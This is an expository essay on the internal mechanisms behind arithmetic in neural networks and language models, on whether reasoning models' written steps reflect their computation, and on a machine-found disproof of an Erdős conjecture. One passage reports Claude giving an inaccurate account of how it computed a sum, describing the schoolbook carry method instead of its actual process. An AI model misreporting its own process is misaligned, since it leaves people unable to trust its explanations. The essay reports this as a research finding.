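Operations on vectors can carry out a definite procedure for addition. If the ten digits are placed 36° apart on a circle, starting with 0, then 6 is a turn of 216° and 9 is a turn of 324°. Together they make 540°, which is a full turn plus 180°. The digit at 180° is 5, so 6 + 9 ends in 5. The circle drops the 10 in 15, so something else has to supply the tens digit.

As a vector, a digit at angle a is (cos a, sin a), so 6 is (−0.81, −0.59) and 9 is (0.81, −0.59). The vector for the sum of two angles comes from two formulas:

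cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

For 6 and 9, the formulas give (−1, 0), the vector for 5. A fixed matrix with rows (0.81, 0.59) and (−0.59, 0.81) can do this for "add 9". But a network that adds any two digits receives both as inputs, and the formulas multiply one input by the other. A fixed matrix cannot multiply its inputs together, so the network also needs non-linear steps.

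To choose an answer, the network can score each digit by the cosine of the angle between it and the result. The right digit scores 1, but its neighbours score 0.81, so a little noise could make the network choose a neighbour instead. On a second circle, with 108° between digits, the neighbours score only −0.31. Adding the two scores gives the right digit 2 and every other digit at most 0.50.

Small networks have learned this method without anyone programming it. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) summarises a 2023 analysis by Neel Nanda and colleagues of a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network used in language models. The network learned addition modulo 113, which gives the remainder when the sum is divided by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the network used circles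 with three to eight different speeds of rotation, and Nanda and colleagues checked their account by deleting parts of the network.

The same network first memorised its training problems and only much later became accurate on new ones. The parts that perform the rotations had begun to form before that sudden improvement. Correct answers to the training problems would not have revealed the change in procedure, because the network gave them both before and after.

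Networks trained with different settings can also learn different procedures for modular addition. Quirke and Barez (2023) found in *Understanding Addition In Transformers* that a one-layer transformer doing ordinary addition of long numbers handled the digit positions in parallel and used different algorithms for different positions.

A simple procedure can look complicated to a researcher who analyses it in the wrong way. Earlier studies of networks that multiply modulo a prime number found a jumble of frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the jumble disappears when the numbers are put in a different order. The network had turned multiplication into addition of the numbers' positions in that order. For multiplication modulo 7, the order is 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, where each number is three times the one before, modulo 7. Counting from 0, 6 is at position 3 and 4 is at position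 4. The positions add up to 7, which wraps around the six positions to 1. The number at position 1 is 3, which is the remainder when 6 × 4 = 24 is divided by 7.

### Helices and partial rules

Those small networks learned only arithmetic. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for rotations in three language models that had learned from ordinary text. When adding two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% of the answers right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

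In all three models, nine quantities captured much of how the model represented a number. One grew steadily with the number, and the other eight gave its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase. On the helix that repeats every 10, for example, 36 and 46 are at the same point around the circle but at different heights.

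Kantamneni and Tegmark used a method called activation patching to test whether the models use this pattern. Suppose a model is working on 20 + 59, and a researcher replaces its vector for 20 with the vector for 36 from another problem. If the answer shifts from 79 towards 95, the new vector contains information that the model uses. In GPT-J, a vector rebuilt from the nine quantities alone worked nearly as well as the full vector. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order did not work. Deleting the nine quantities did about as much damage as deleting the whole vector.

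GPT-J copies the helices for the two numbers to the place where the answer will appear, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect the model combines the helices using formulas like those above, but they could not isolate this step. They have good evidence for what the model starts with and produces, but not for the calculation in between.

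In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined individual neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. Each neuron computes one number in a layer's non-linear step. One neuron in Llama 3 8B was active for subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and raised the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons responded to patterns such as an even first number.

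Rules like these can combine to give an exact answer. Suppose one rule favours answers between 150 and 180, another favours answers ending in 8, and a third favours answers between 130 and 165. The first two leave 158, 168 and 178, and the third leaves only 158.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this kind. When they switched off the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems that rule applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems generally fell less. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised list of answers. More of the matched neurons applied to problems the model got wrong than to problems it got right, so the errors did not come from a shortage of rules. But on the problems it got wrong, those neurons together gave the correct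 answer slightly less support.

The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. A neuron that responds to even numbers responds to a position on the circle that repeats every 2, and Kantamneni and Tegmark also found neurons whose activity rises and falls regularly with the numbers and their sum. The helix describes how the model represents numbers, and many of the rules may describe how single neurons use that representation. But Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of rule by looking for patterns they could recognise, which they acknowledge may impose human categories on the model.

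### Two paths to 95

Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024, computes 36 + 59. They built a substitute network that approximately reproduces the model's activations using 30 million "features", then traced which features affected which others. Each feature is active for relatively few inputs, and many have a recognisable meaning. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the result, and *Circuit Tracing* explains the method.

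To add 36 and 59, Claude computed the approximate size of the sum and its last digit in parallel. On one path, a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

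The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no written sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of publication is 1959 plus the volume number. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the year Claude predicted changed from 1995 to 1998. This is strong evidence that the feature helps Claude add, because the last digit changed as expected in a context unlike ordinary arithmetic.

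The tracing method has serious limits. The substitute network is an inexact copy of Claude. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successful ones.

### Why finding information is not enough

Researchers often read information from a model's activations with a probe, a small program trained to predict some fact from them, such as a digit of the answer. But as Millière and Buckner point out, the model may not use the information that a probe finds.

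Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B works out what month is six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same mechanism it uses for ordinary sums. Later layers then turn 14 into February. The model also represents the months on a circle, which a probe can find in its activations, but it doesn't get the answer by turning halfway around that circle.

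They tested this by moving activations between problems. When they put activations from the question about August into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never became more likely to name a month. Moving activations from 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer "February". The circle of months did not appear at the answer position until several layers after the addition.

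In one layer, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, made most of the layer's contribution to addition. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%.

The same method can show where an error occurs. The model gets some questions wrong, such as which month comes twenty months after October. When Feucht and colleagues moved activations from such questions into ordinary sums, the model gave the correct total (30 in this example) 63% of the time. In those cases, it had added correctly in the month question but failed to convert the total into a month.

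Even a successful intervention can be misleading. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, looked for a carried 1 in Llama 3.1 8B. If the model uses the schoolbook method, then replacing "carry" in 27 + 64 with "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. They found a combination of activations that usually passed this test. But deleting it reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly seemed to depend on it.

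As a simplified example, suppose the model contains two numbers, u and s. The value of u is 1 when a sum involves a carry and −1 when it does not, but no later layer uses u. The value of s is normally 0, and later layers reduce the tens digit if s is −1.

A researcher might describe the same activations by the total u + s and the difference u − s. Both are 1 for 27 + 64 and −1 for 18 + 11. If the researcher changes the total for 27 + 64 to −1 and leaves the difference at 1, u becomes 0 and s becomes −1, so the answer falls by 10. This intervention connects u to s, although they are not connected when the model adds normally.

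Deleting the proposed mechanism is therefore a useful further test. Feucht and colleagues' 28 neurons passed it, as did the helix in GPT-J. This test is not decisive either, because a model can sometimes compensate for a missing part, as Sutter and colleagues point out.

### How people add

A person adding 36 and 59 in columns starts on the right. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. People also use other methods, such as adding 60 to 36 and then subtracting 1.

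Children's methods of adding change as they learn. To add 3 and 5, a young child may count out both numbers from one. Later the child may start at 5 and count "6, 7, 8", and eventually remember the answer. The psychologist Robert Siegler found that a child often uses several of these methods during the same period. The child's average response times can then seem to fit a single method that the child uses only some of the time. Averaging would have similarly hidden the differences between the people in Townsend and Fifić's experiment.

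Brown and Burton explained many subtraction errors as a mostly correct procedure with a faulty step. In 103 − 45, for example, a child has to borrow from a 0. Some children change the 0 to a 9 but don't take 1 from the hundreds, so they answer 158 instead of 58. A child with this fault can get every problem right until one requires borrowing from a 0.

Language models make systematic errors too. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the model Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers. The model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to predict each carry before it has written the digits further right. Wen and colleagues call the amount that the columns to the right contribute to a column its carry potential. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the carry potential at the hundreds column is 14/10 + 11/100 =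 1.51, and the carry is the whole-number part, 1.

The model was most often wrong by one when the carry potential was close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the potential with some random error and then rounds down. Fitting this account to the model's mistakes gave the error a standard deviation of about 0.05. With that much error, a potential of 0.98 would produce a wrong carry about 34% of the time, and a potential of 0.5 almost never would. Their formula accounted for 80% of the variation in error rates.

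Column addition does not predict this pattern. A potential of 0.98 can come from a column that adds up to 9 followed by one that adds up to 8. A child working from the right has nothing to carry in either column, so this case should be easy.

Wen and colleagues also changed activations in the last layer and found that a smaller change altered the answer when the potential was near a whole number. This is weaker evidence than the errors, because they moved the activations from those typical of the answer 4 towards those typical of 5, which could change the answer whether or not the model represents a carry potential. In a separate test, they got 96.0% of digits right by combining a probe's estimate of the column sum with the true carry, but only 90.5% by combining the true column sum with a probe's estimate of the carry potential. This suggests that the carry is the main source of error.

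### Same answer, different process

A person who adds in columns and Claude both get 95 for 36 + 59, and both use a memorised fact about 6 and 9. But the person gets the tens digit by carrying, while Claude gets it by estimating the size of the sum, so the two are only weakly equivalent on this problem.

Their errors should differ too. A person who forgets to carry will answer 85. Claude might also answer 85 if its estimate is too low, or 105 if the estimate is too high. A bad estimate could also produce an error of 10 in 32 + 54, where there is nothing to carry. The pattern of errors over many problems could therefore distinguish the two procedures, though a single answer of 85 would not.

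Column addition takes another step for each extra column. Llama 3.1 8B represents any whole number up to 999 as one token, so 6 + 9 and 436 + 259 pass through the same number of layers before it answers. If we count layers as steps, the model and a person doing column addition fail Pylyshyn's test of complexity equivalence. Qwen3-4B is more like a person in this respect because it writes one digit at a time, but it starts with the leftmost digit instead of the rightmost.

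Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95. Claude replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. When they traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same features for size and last digit as before, so Claude had not used the schoolbook method it described.

This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who explain their behaviour from general knowledge instead of observing its causes. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process. Claude also gave its explanation after answering, and Ericsson and Simon would expect even a person's report to be less reliable then than during the task. This is only one example. Claude wrote out no steps before answering, so we can't tell from it whether such steps would have been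 accurate.

### Following variables

Partial rules for arithmetic seem to support the criticism that language models only match patterns. Millière and Buckner discuss a version of this criticism which holds that the models do well on problems similar to their training examples but not on dissimilar ones. Small sums are a poor test of this, because there are only 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and a model may have seen many of them in training.

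*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) describes a better test, in which a network learned to find the value of a variable in 17-line computer programs. A shorter program might contain the lines a = 5, b = a, c = 7 and d = b. To find d, the network has to trace d to b, b to a, and a to 5, while ignoring c. Remembering that d was 5 does not help with the next program, where d may have another value.

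An ordinary computer stores each value at an address in its memory. This network had no such memory built in, but experiments that changed its activations showed that it had learned to use its vectors similarly. Some attention steps moved information between lines to keep track of which value belonged to which variable.

So networks of this type can learn a procedure that works for different names and values, and in that sense they can do more than match surface patterns. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that a neural network either fails to explain this kind of systematic thought or merely implements a conventional symbol system. The variable-tracking network performs an operation typical of symbol systems, but Millière and Buckner note that researchers still disagree about whether such networks implement one.

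The network in this result also learned only one artificial task, so the result does not establish that a language model trained on ordinary text follows variables in the same way. There is some evidence that such models use a related mechanism. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that, on certain tasks, language models keep track of which properties belong to which thing by adding matching vectors to their representations. Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama uses the same neurons to add numbers, months and hours is also hard to reconcile with a separate set of memorised patterns for each subject.

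Other tests have found less general procedures. Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers trained on artificial data handled new combinations of known words almost perfectly, but failed almost completely when a sentence had more levels of nested phrases than any in training. The tests' design may explain some of this failure, since the networks did significantly better after researchers removed misleading regularities from the training data.

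## The written steps of reasoning models

Claude added 36 and 59 and gave the answer before explaining how it had done so, so the explanation could not have helped produce the answer. A reasoning model writes its steps first, and they become part of the input it uses to compute the answer. These steps often read like a transcript of a person thinking aloud.

In 2022, researchers found that language models did better on simple logic and maths problems when the prompt included worked examples or asked them to "think step by step". According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, models trained to think step by step unprompted began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024.

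Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, as Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues explain in *Beyond Semantics* (2025). The model receives a question and writes a series of tokens, then an answer. A program checks the answer, and training makes sequences that ended in a correct answer more likely. Developers typically don't reward or penalise the steps themselves. If one attempt at 12 × 13 contains "120 + 36 = 156" and another contains "110 + 46 = 156", both earn the full reward for answering 156, although 110 and 46 have nothing to do with the problem.

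### What a written token does

To produce each new token, a language model runs through all its layers again with the text so far as its input. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, point out that only this text carries information from one round to the next. In practice, the program also stores activations from earlier rounds to save time, but the model could recompute them from the text.

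Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who forgets all their work every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. They would write down the partial results they need, leave out the calculations that produced them, and perhaps use private abbreviations. An observer could easily misread the board, even though the person depends on it completely.

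A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence before it writes a token. Millière and Buckner cite theoretical work showing that models that write intermediate steps can solve inherently serial problems that are impossible in a single pass. For example, a model tracking a ball hidden under one of several cups through a thousand swaps can write down the ball's position after each swap, so it only has to work out one swap at a time. This is a good reason to expect written steps to matter on long problems, but it doesn't show whether a particular model uses its steps this way.

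Even steps that a system needs may be a poor record of what it does. Levy and colleagues give the example of the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number depends on all the earlier ones, so 42 is 1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1. A program that writes one number per round needs the first five numbers to calculate 42, but its list contains none of these multiplications. Another program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one back. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and a reader would think every number was wrong.

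A model's written steps play a more direct role in producing its answer than a person's verbal reports do, because the model's tokens serve as its memory between rounds. Newell and Simon's student could have worked in silence, and his remarks were evidence of what he was attending to. However, training a model for correct answers does not require its tokens to describe the computation. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubted reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write faithful steps.

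Whether the steps are valid is therefore a separate question from whether they affect the answer. Whether they resemble a person's steps is a third question.

### Whether the steps are valid

It is hard to check pages of ordinary language for validity, so Valmeekam and colleagues trained small networks to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a search by a standard algorithm called A*, and the path it found. A* repeatedly explores from the cell with the lowest value of:

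f = g + h

The number g is how many steps the cell is from the start, and h is how many rows and columns lie between the cell and the goal. A cell five steps from the start, and three columns and two rows from the goal, has an f (g + h) of 10. The record lists every cell that the algorithm adds to its candidates or finishes with, so a program can check each entry.

After training on 500,000 mazes, one network found a correct path through 79.9% of new mazes of the same type. The search it had written was valid in 97.7% of those cases. A second network, trained on a less regular type of maze, solved 56.2%. Its search was valid for 81.1% of its correct paths, so nearly a fifth of them followed invalid steps.

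Further reinforcement learning raised the second network's accuracy to 89.1%, while the proportion of its searches that were valid fell to 43.4%. The first network also became more accurate, but about 98% of its searches remained valid. Rewarding correct answers can therefore make the steps worse, though it does not always.

In a separate test, a network had to solve mazes that required longer searches than any in its training. On the mazes with the longest searches, only 51.8% of its correct paths came after a valid search. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the network had learned the style of the algorithm without its mechanism. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the 51.8% figure, because a single error makes a whole search invalid. These searches contained at least 4,000 tokens, or about 800 operations. If errors were equally likely at every operation, a network that got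 99.9% of operations right would write a valid search only 45% of the time.

### Whether the steps affect the answer

Valmeekam and colleagues also trained networks on the wrong records, by giving each maze the search from a different maze. With the first type of maze, accuracy on new examples was:

| Training examples contained | Correct paths |
|---|---|
| Only the maze and the path | 10.0% |
| The correct search as well | 79.9% |
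| A search from another maze | 83.3% |

None of the searches written by the network with the wrong records was valid. The corresponding network for the second type of maze solved 95.4% of mazes of an unfamiliar kind, while the one with correct records solved 62.1%.

Learning to write out a search helped, even when the search was for a different maze. This is strong evidence that steps can be useful without being meaningful. The network trained on correct records may still have used what it wrote, since the two networks may have learned to use their tokens differently. To test that, researchers would have to change an entry while the network was solving a maze and see whether its path changed. These networks also had only about 380 million parameters and were trained only on mazes, although Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results after further training a language model with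 eight billion parameters.

Strings of dots can sometimes replace a readable chain of steps, according to a 2024 paper by researchers at New York University that Quanta Magazine describes. This is possible because any extra token gives the model a little more computation. Dots can provide room for calculations that run side by side, but they cannot carry a partial result from one round to the next. For example, they cannot record where the ball is after the latest swap, because the next dot is the same wherever the ball is. The finding therefore does not conflict with the theoretical work on serial problems.

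Subbarao Kambhampati, who leads the group behind the maze experiments, suspects that reasoning models work by "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning. He compares the steps to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), his group's position paper, criticises researchers who interpret the word "aha" as a sign of insight or the length of the text as a measure of effort. The hypothesis fits the experiments with dots and wrong mazes, but it less easily explains how models solve problems where each step needs the exact result of the one before.

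*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) scored each step in existing models' solutions by its causal contribution to the answer. According to Quanta Magazine, between 30% and 60% of the steps that leading open models wrote for standard maths problems had minimal effect, and removing half of the steps barely reduced accuracy. The remaining 40% to 70% had a larger effect, but they were often interleaved with the others, so a reader cannot simply skip to them. By the paper's own account, the method is approximate and may miss some causal paths.

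*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 leading models, some of them proprietary, by removing steps from their written reasoning one at a time. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary for the answer, compared with 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, on school maths problems.

A low figure can occur even when the steps contribute to the answer. If a model calculates 12 × 13 by partial products and then checks the result by repeated addition, we can remove either calculation and still get 156, even though both support the answer. The tests also included judging whether a piece of text was positive or negative, which a strong model can probably do without writing any steps. Steps should matter most on problems that need more operations in sequence than the model can perform in one pass.

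Writing steps can also make answers worse. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* examined tasks on which deliberation makes people less accurate. On one such task, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 36.3 percentage points lower than GPT-4o, which does not write steps by default. This suggests that the steps influenced the answers, though the two models also differ in other ways.

The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed acknowledged that results from small open models may not apply to the strongest ones. This is difficult to check because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw steps of their reasoning models. In 2026, OpenAI released the "chain of thought" behind a mathematical proof, but it was a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Such a summary can explain the proof but does not record how the model found it.

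### Token counts and human response times

The number of tokens a reasoning model writes might be informative even if the words are not. In 2025, Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues measured how long people took to solve problems and compared this with the number of tokens reasoning models wrote for the same problems. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains that they counted tokens instead of measuring the models' running time because running time depends on the hardware.

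They used seven tasks. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, give the numbers of problems and people for six of them:

| Task | Problems | People |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in words (two tasks) | 168 | 60 |
| Syllogisms | 32 | 24 |
| Judging whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 |
| Relational reasoning, such as working out who is tallest | 84 | 310 |
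| Intuitive judgements about causes | 144 | 58 |

In the seventh task, the ARC challenge, people and models had to work out how one coloured grid had turned into another and apply the same change to a new grid.

Within each task, models tended to use more tokens on the problems that took people longer. The average correlation for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.57, which corresponds to about a third of the variation in response times. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) gives a range of 0.34 to 0.89. Across tasks, the correlation between average times and average token counts was 0.97, but this is based on only seven tasks. Arithmetic was the quickest for both people and models, and the ARC challenge was the slowest.

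Longer questions take people longer to read and also lead models to write more, which could explain why token counts correlate with response times. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested this in a task where people chose between possible explanations. Question length predicted response time well, with a correlation of 0.67. Token counts and response times were still correlated after a correction for length, so reading time cannot be the whole explanation in that task.

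Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, tested whether accuracy depended on the tokens. They varied how much the open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote on six of the tasks, and in one condition removed the steps entirely. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six. Across 12 sums, the model also used about as many tokens for one-digit numbers as for two-digit numbers, although people took longer over the two-digit ones.

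Hu and Wang found that changing the model's effort setting hardly altered the number of tokens it wrote for arithmetic, so that part of the test was unlikely to affect accuracy. Removing the written steps is a much better test, because if a model can answer equally well without them, the number of steps does not measure what the model needs to do to find the answer.

But the token counts do reflect some fine differences in difficulty. Hu and Wang compared easier sums with harder ones in four ways, such as sums without carrying against sums with it, for two sizes of GPT-OSS at three effort settings. The models used more tokens on the harder sums in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying slowed people significantly when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words, and the larger model's token counts followed the same pattern, which a general habit of writing too much would not explain.

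Vankov and colleagues suggest that models write more for harder problems because their training data paired such problems with longer demonstrations. Hu and Wang cite evidence against the simplest version of this idea. When researchers trained smaller models to imitate the written steps of reasoning models, the average correlation with human times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. If imitating long demonstrations were enough, the correlation should have stayed about the same.

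The maze experiments suggest that imitation can still produce part of the effect. When ranked by length, the first network's searches were in almost the same order as those of A* on the type of maze it had learned from (rank correlation 0.98), but this relationship disappeared on the other type. Token counts might likewise follow difficulty only on familiar kinds of problem, so a stronger test of de Varda and colleagues' finding would use problems unlike those in training.

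Using token counts to predict response times requires a linking hypothesis. Shah and colleagues warn that a model's activations may contain information about the answer before the model writes any steps, in which case a longer text need not mean a longer search for the answer. Even a perfect correlation between token counts and response times would not establish that people and the model take the same steps. Similarly, the linear increase in Sternberg's response times did not establish that people search one item at a time.

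De Varda and colleagues do not claim that it would. They have since defended the finding as a similarity in how people and models respond to the demands of a problem, which is closer to Marr's top level than to his middle one. De Varda told MIT News that models often write errors or nonsense on the way to a correct answer, and that the real computation probably doesn't happen in language.

Researchers who compared the content of people's and models' steps have found clear differences. The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think* describes a task in which a person and DeepSeek-R1 each designed a health care reform. Both broke the problem into parts. The person also named a strategy, judged how credible the sources were and remarked that the outcome was surprising, while DeepSeek-R1's steps rarely showed a change of strategy or reflection on its progress. Across the tasks in the study,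 people switched more flexibly between ways of representing a problem, and models produced longer, more repetitive chains of steps. It is unclear whether these differences also hold for proprietary models.

### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved short versions but showed a "complete accuracy collapse" beyond a certain length. As the puzzles approached that length, the models also began to write fewer tokens, although they had room for more.

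The drop in tokens is evidence against the idea that token counts measure difficulty, at least on problems a model cannot solve. It is weaker evidence that models differ from people, who may also give up quickly on a problem that looks hopeless.

Critics objected to the design of the test. The models had to list every move, and a tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. The longest lists could exceed a model's output limit. Some of the river-crossing puzzles, which resemble the missionaries and cannibals problem, had no solution, because six pairs cannot cross under the rules in a boat that holds three. These objections invalidate the results on those puzzles, but the models also failed on shorter puzzles that had solutions.

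A sudden collapse can also come from occasional errors. Suppose a model uses the correct procedure and gets each move right 99.9% of the time. It will complete a seven-disk tower, which takes 127 moves, about 88% of the time. The rate falls to 36% for ten disks and 2% for twelve, which take 4,095 moves. A person writing out that many moves by hand would probably make a mistake too, and we would not conclude that they were unable to reason.

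But slips at a constant rate do not explain all the results. One model almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, yet failed on a river crossing that takes only 11. The tower is a standard exercise in programming courses, so the model had probably seen many more solutions to it. This fits Kambhampati's view that such models usually depend on examples and have not learned the underlying algorithm. In his account, the Apple paper showed how far their training lets them follow a procedure.

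The models in the Apple paper are now old. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the results came from a quirk in how developers had trained the models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards "do not suffer from this issue". The collapse was not a permanent limit of reasoning models. Kambhampati agrees that newer models can follow procedures further, but says the improvement is uneven and comes from more examples and better reward signals.

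Success on longer towers would not show which of these explanations is right, because a model could succeed by learning the algorithm or by practising on many similar puzzles. A better test would use newly invented rules and compare puzzles that need the same number of moves. If a model applies whatever procedure the rules require, its accuracy should depend mainly on the number and difficulty of the moves, and much less on whether the puzzle resembles one in its training data.

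## Machine-found proofs and whether simulated reasoning is reasoning

On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased reasoning models had disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. The proof is correct, and the model cannot simply have copied it, because nobody had found one before. But people who accept the proof still disagree about whether the model reasoned.

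### The unit distance problem

Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points with one unit between neighbours gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because most points have four neighbours one unit away and each pair involves two points.

A finer grid gives most points more neighbors exactly one unit away, as Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* explains. If the spacing is 1/5, most points have 12 such neighbors. Four are five steps away along a row or column, and the other eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². With a spacing of 1/√65 there are 16, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². But these neighbors are more steps away, so the grid needs more points before most of them have all 16 neighbors inside it.

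By choosing the best spacing for each n, Erdős obtained a number of pairs that grows like this, where C is a constant:

n^(1 + C / log log n)

The fraction in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and most mathematicians believed him.

The model proved that, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs. The extra part of the exponent no longer shrinks as n grows. The model's proof gives no value for δ, but Will Sawin soon showed in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) that δ can be 0.014. The best known upper bound, from 1984, grows like n^(4/3), so the exact growth rate is still unknown.

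### How the new arrangement works

We can write each point of a grid as a complex number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Some primes can be factored in this number system, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). The two factors are mirror images, so they have the same length, and dividing 2 + i by 2 − i gives a number of length 1, (3 + 4i)/5. In the grid with spacing 1/5, this is the step three across and four up. The prime 13 also factors, and using both primes gives more steps of length 1. But each new prime requires a finer grid, which is why Erdős's method gains so little.

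The model kept the list of primes fixed and enlarged the number system instead. In a system of size f, each of t chosen primes splits into f mirror-image pairs of factors. There are then 2^(tf) ways to choose one factor from every pair. These choices fall into at most H^f groups, for some fixed H, and each choice in a group gives a different step of length 1. The largest group therefore gives at least this many steps:

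2^(tf) / H^f = (2^t / H)^f

If 2^t is greater than H, the number of steps grows exponentially with f. The number of points also grows exponentially, but the number of steps can still grow as a fixed power of it. For example, if there are n = 1,000^f points and each has 2^f others one unit away, then each has about n^0.1 others at that distance, however large f becomes, because 2 is about 1,000^0.1. The proof first arranges the points in a grid in a space of many dimensions, then projects them onto a plane in a way that keeps the steps at length 1.

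The model still had to make 2^t greater than H. It built its number systems from ℓ starting primes, so the logarithm of H grows roughly like ℓ log ℓ, while t can grow like ℓ². Doubling ℓ can therefore make t about four times as large while only a little more than doubling the logarithm of H, so 2^t eventually exceeds H. Older theorems show that number systems of this kind exist for arbitrarily large f.

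### From the prompt to a checked proof

OpenAI was testing a general-purpose reasoning model, not one built for mathematics, on a collection of Erdős's problems. According to OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, another AI wrote the prompt, which asked for a proof or a disproof without revealing which was possible. An automated grader rated the answer very likely to be correct before any person studied it closely. Mathematicians then confirmed the proof, and people edited and expanded it for publication.

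*Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a 14,831-line version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. This version takes only two earlier theorems as given. According to Understanding AI, the model found the proof in about half of its attempts, even with the largest token budget that OpenAI tested.

Nine mathematicians simplified the proof and commented on it in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Sawin explained why people had missed the proof. The natural way to extend Erdős's method is to pick one larger number system and let the grid grow. Every such system gives the same rate as before, so nothing suggests that a sequence of ever larger systems would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited size. He had also considered letting the size increase, but such constructions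 are hard to follow and often fail.

Arul Shankar read the model's chain of thought and found that the model spent most of it trying to disprove the conjecture. It went quickly through ideas from many areas and became methodical once it reached the important one. Shankar credited it with "original ingenious ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood was more reserved. She believed that the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent on the model's proof, though without that proof they had no particular reason to look. She also warned that looking at one success leaves out all the times an AI has wrongly claimed a proof.

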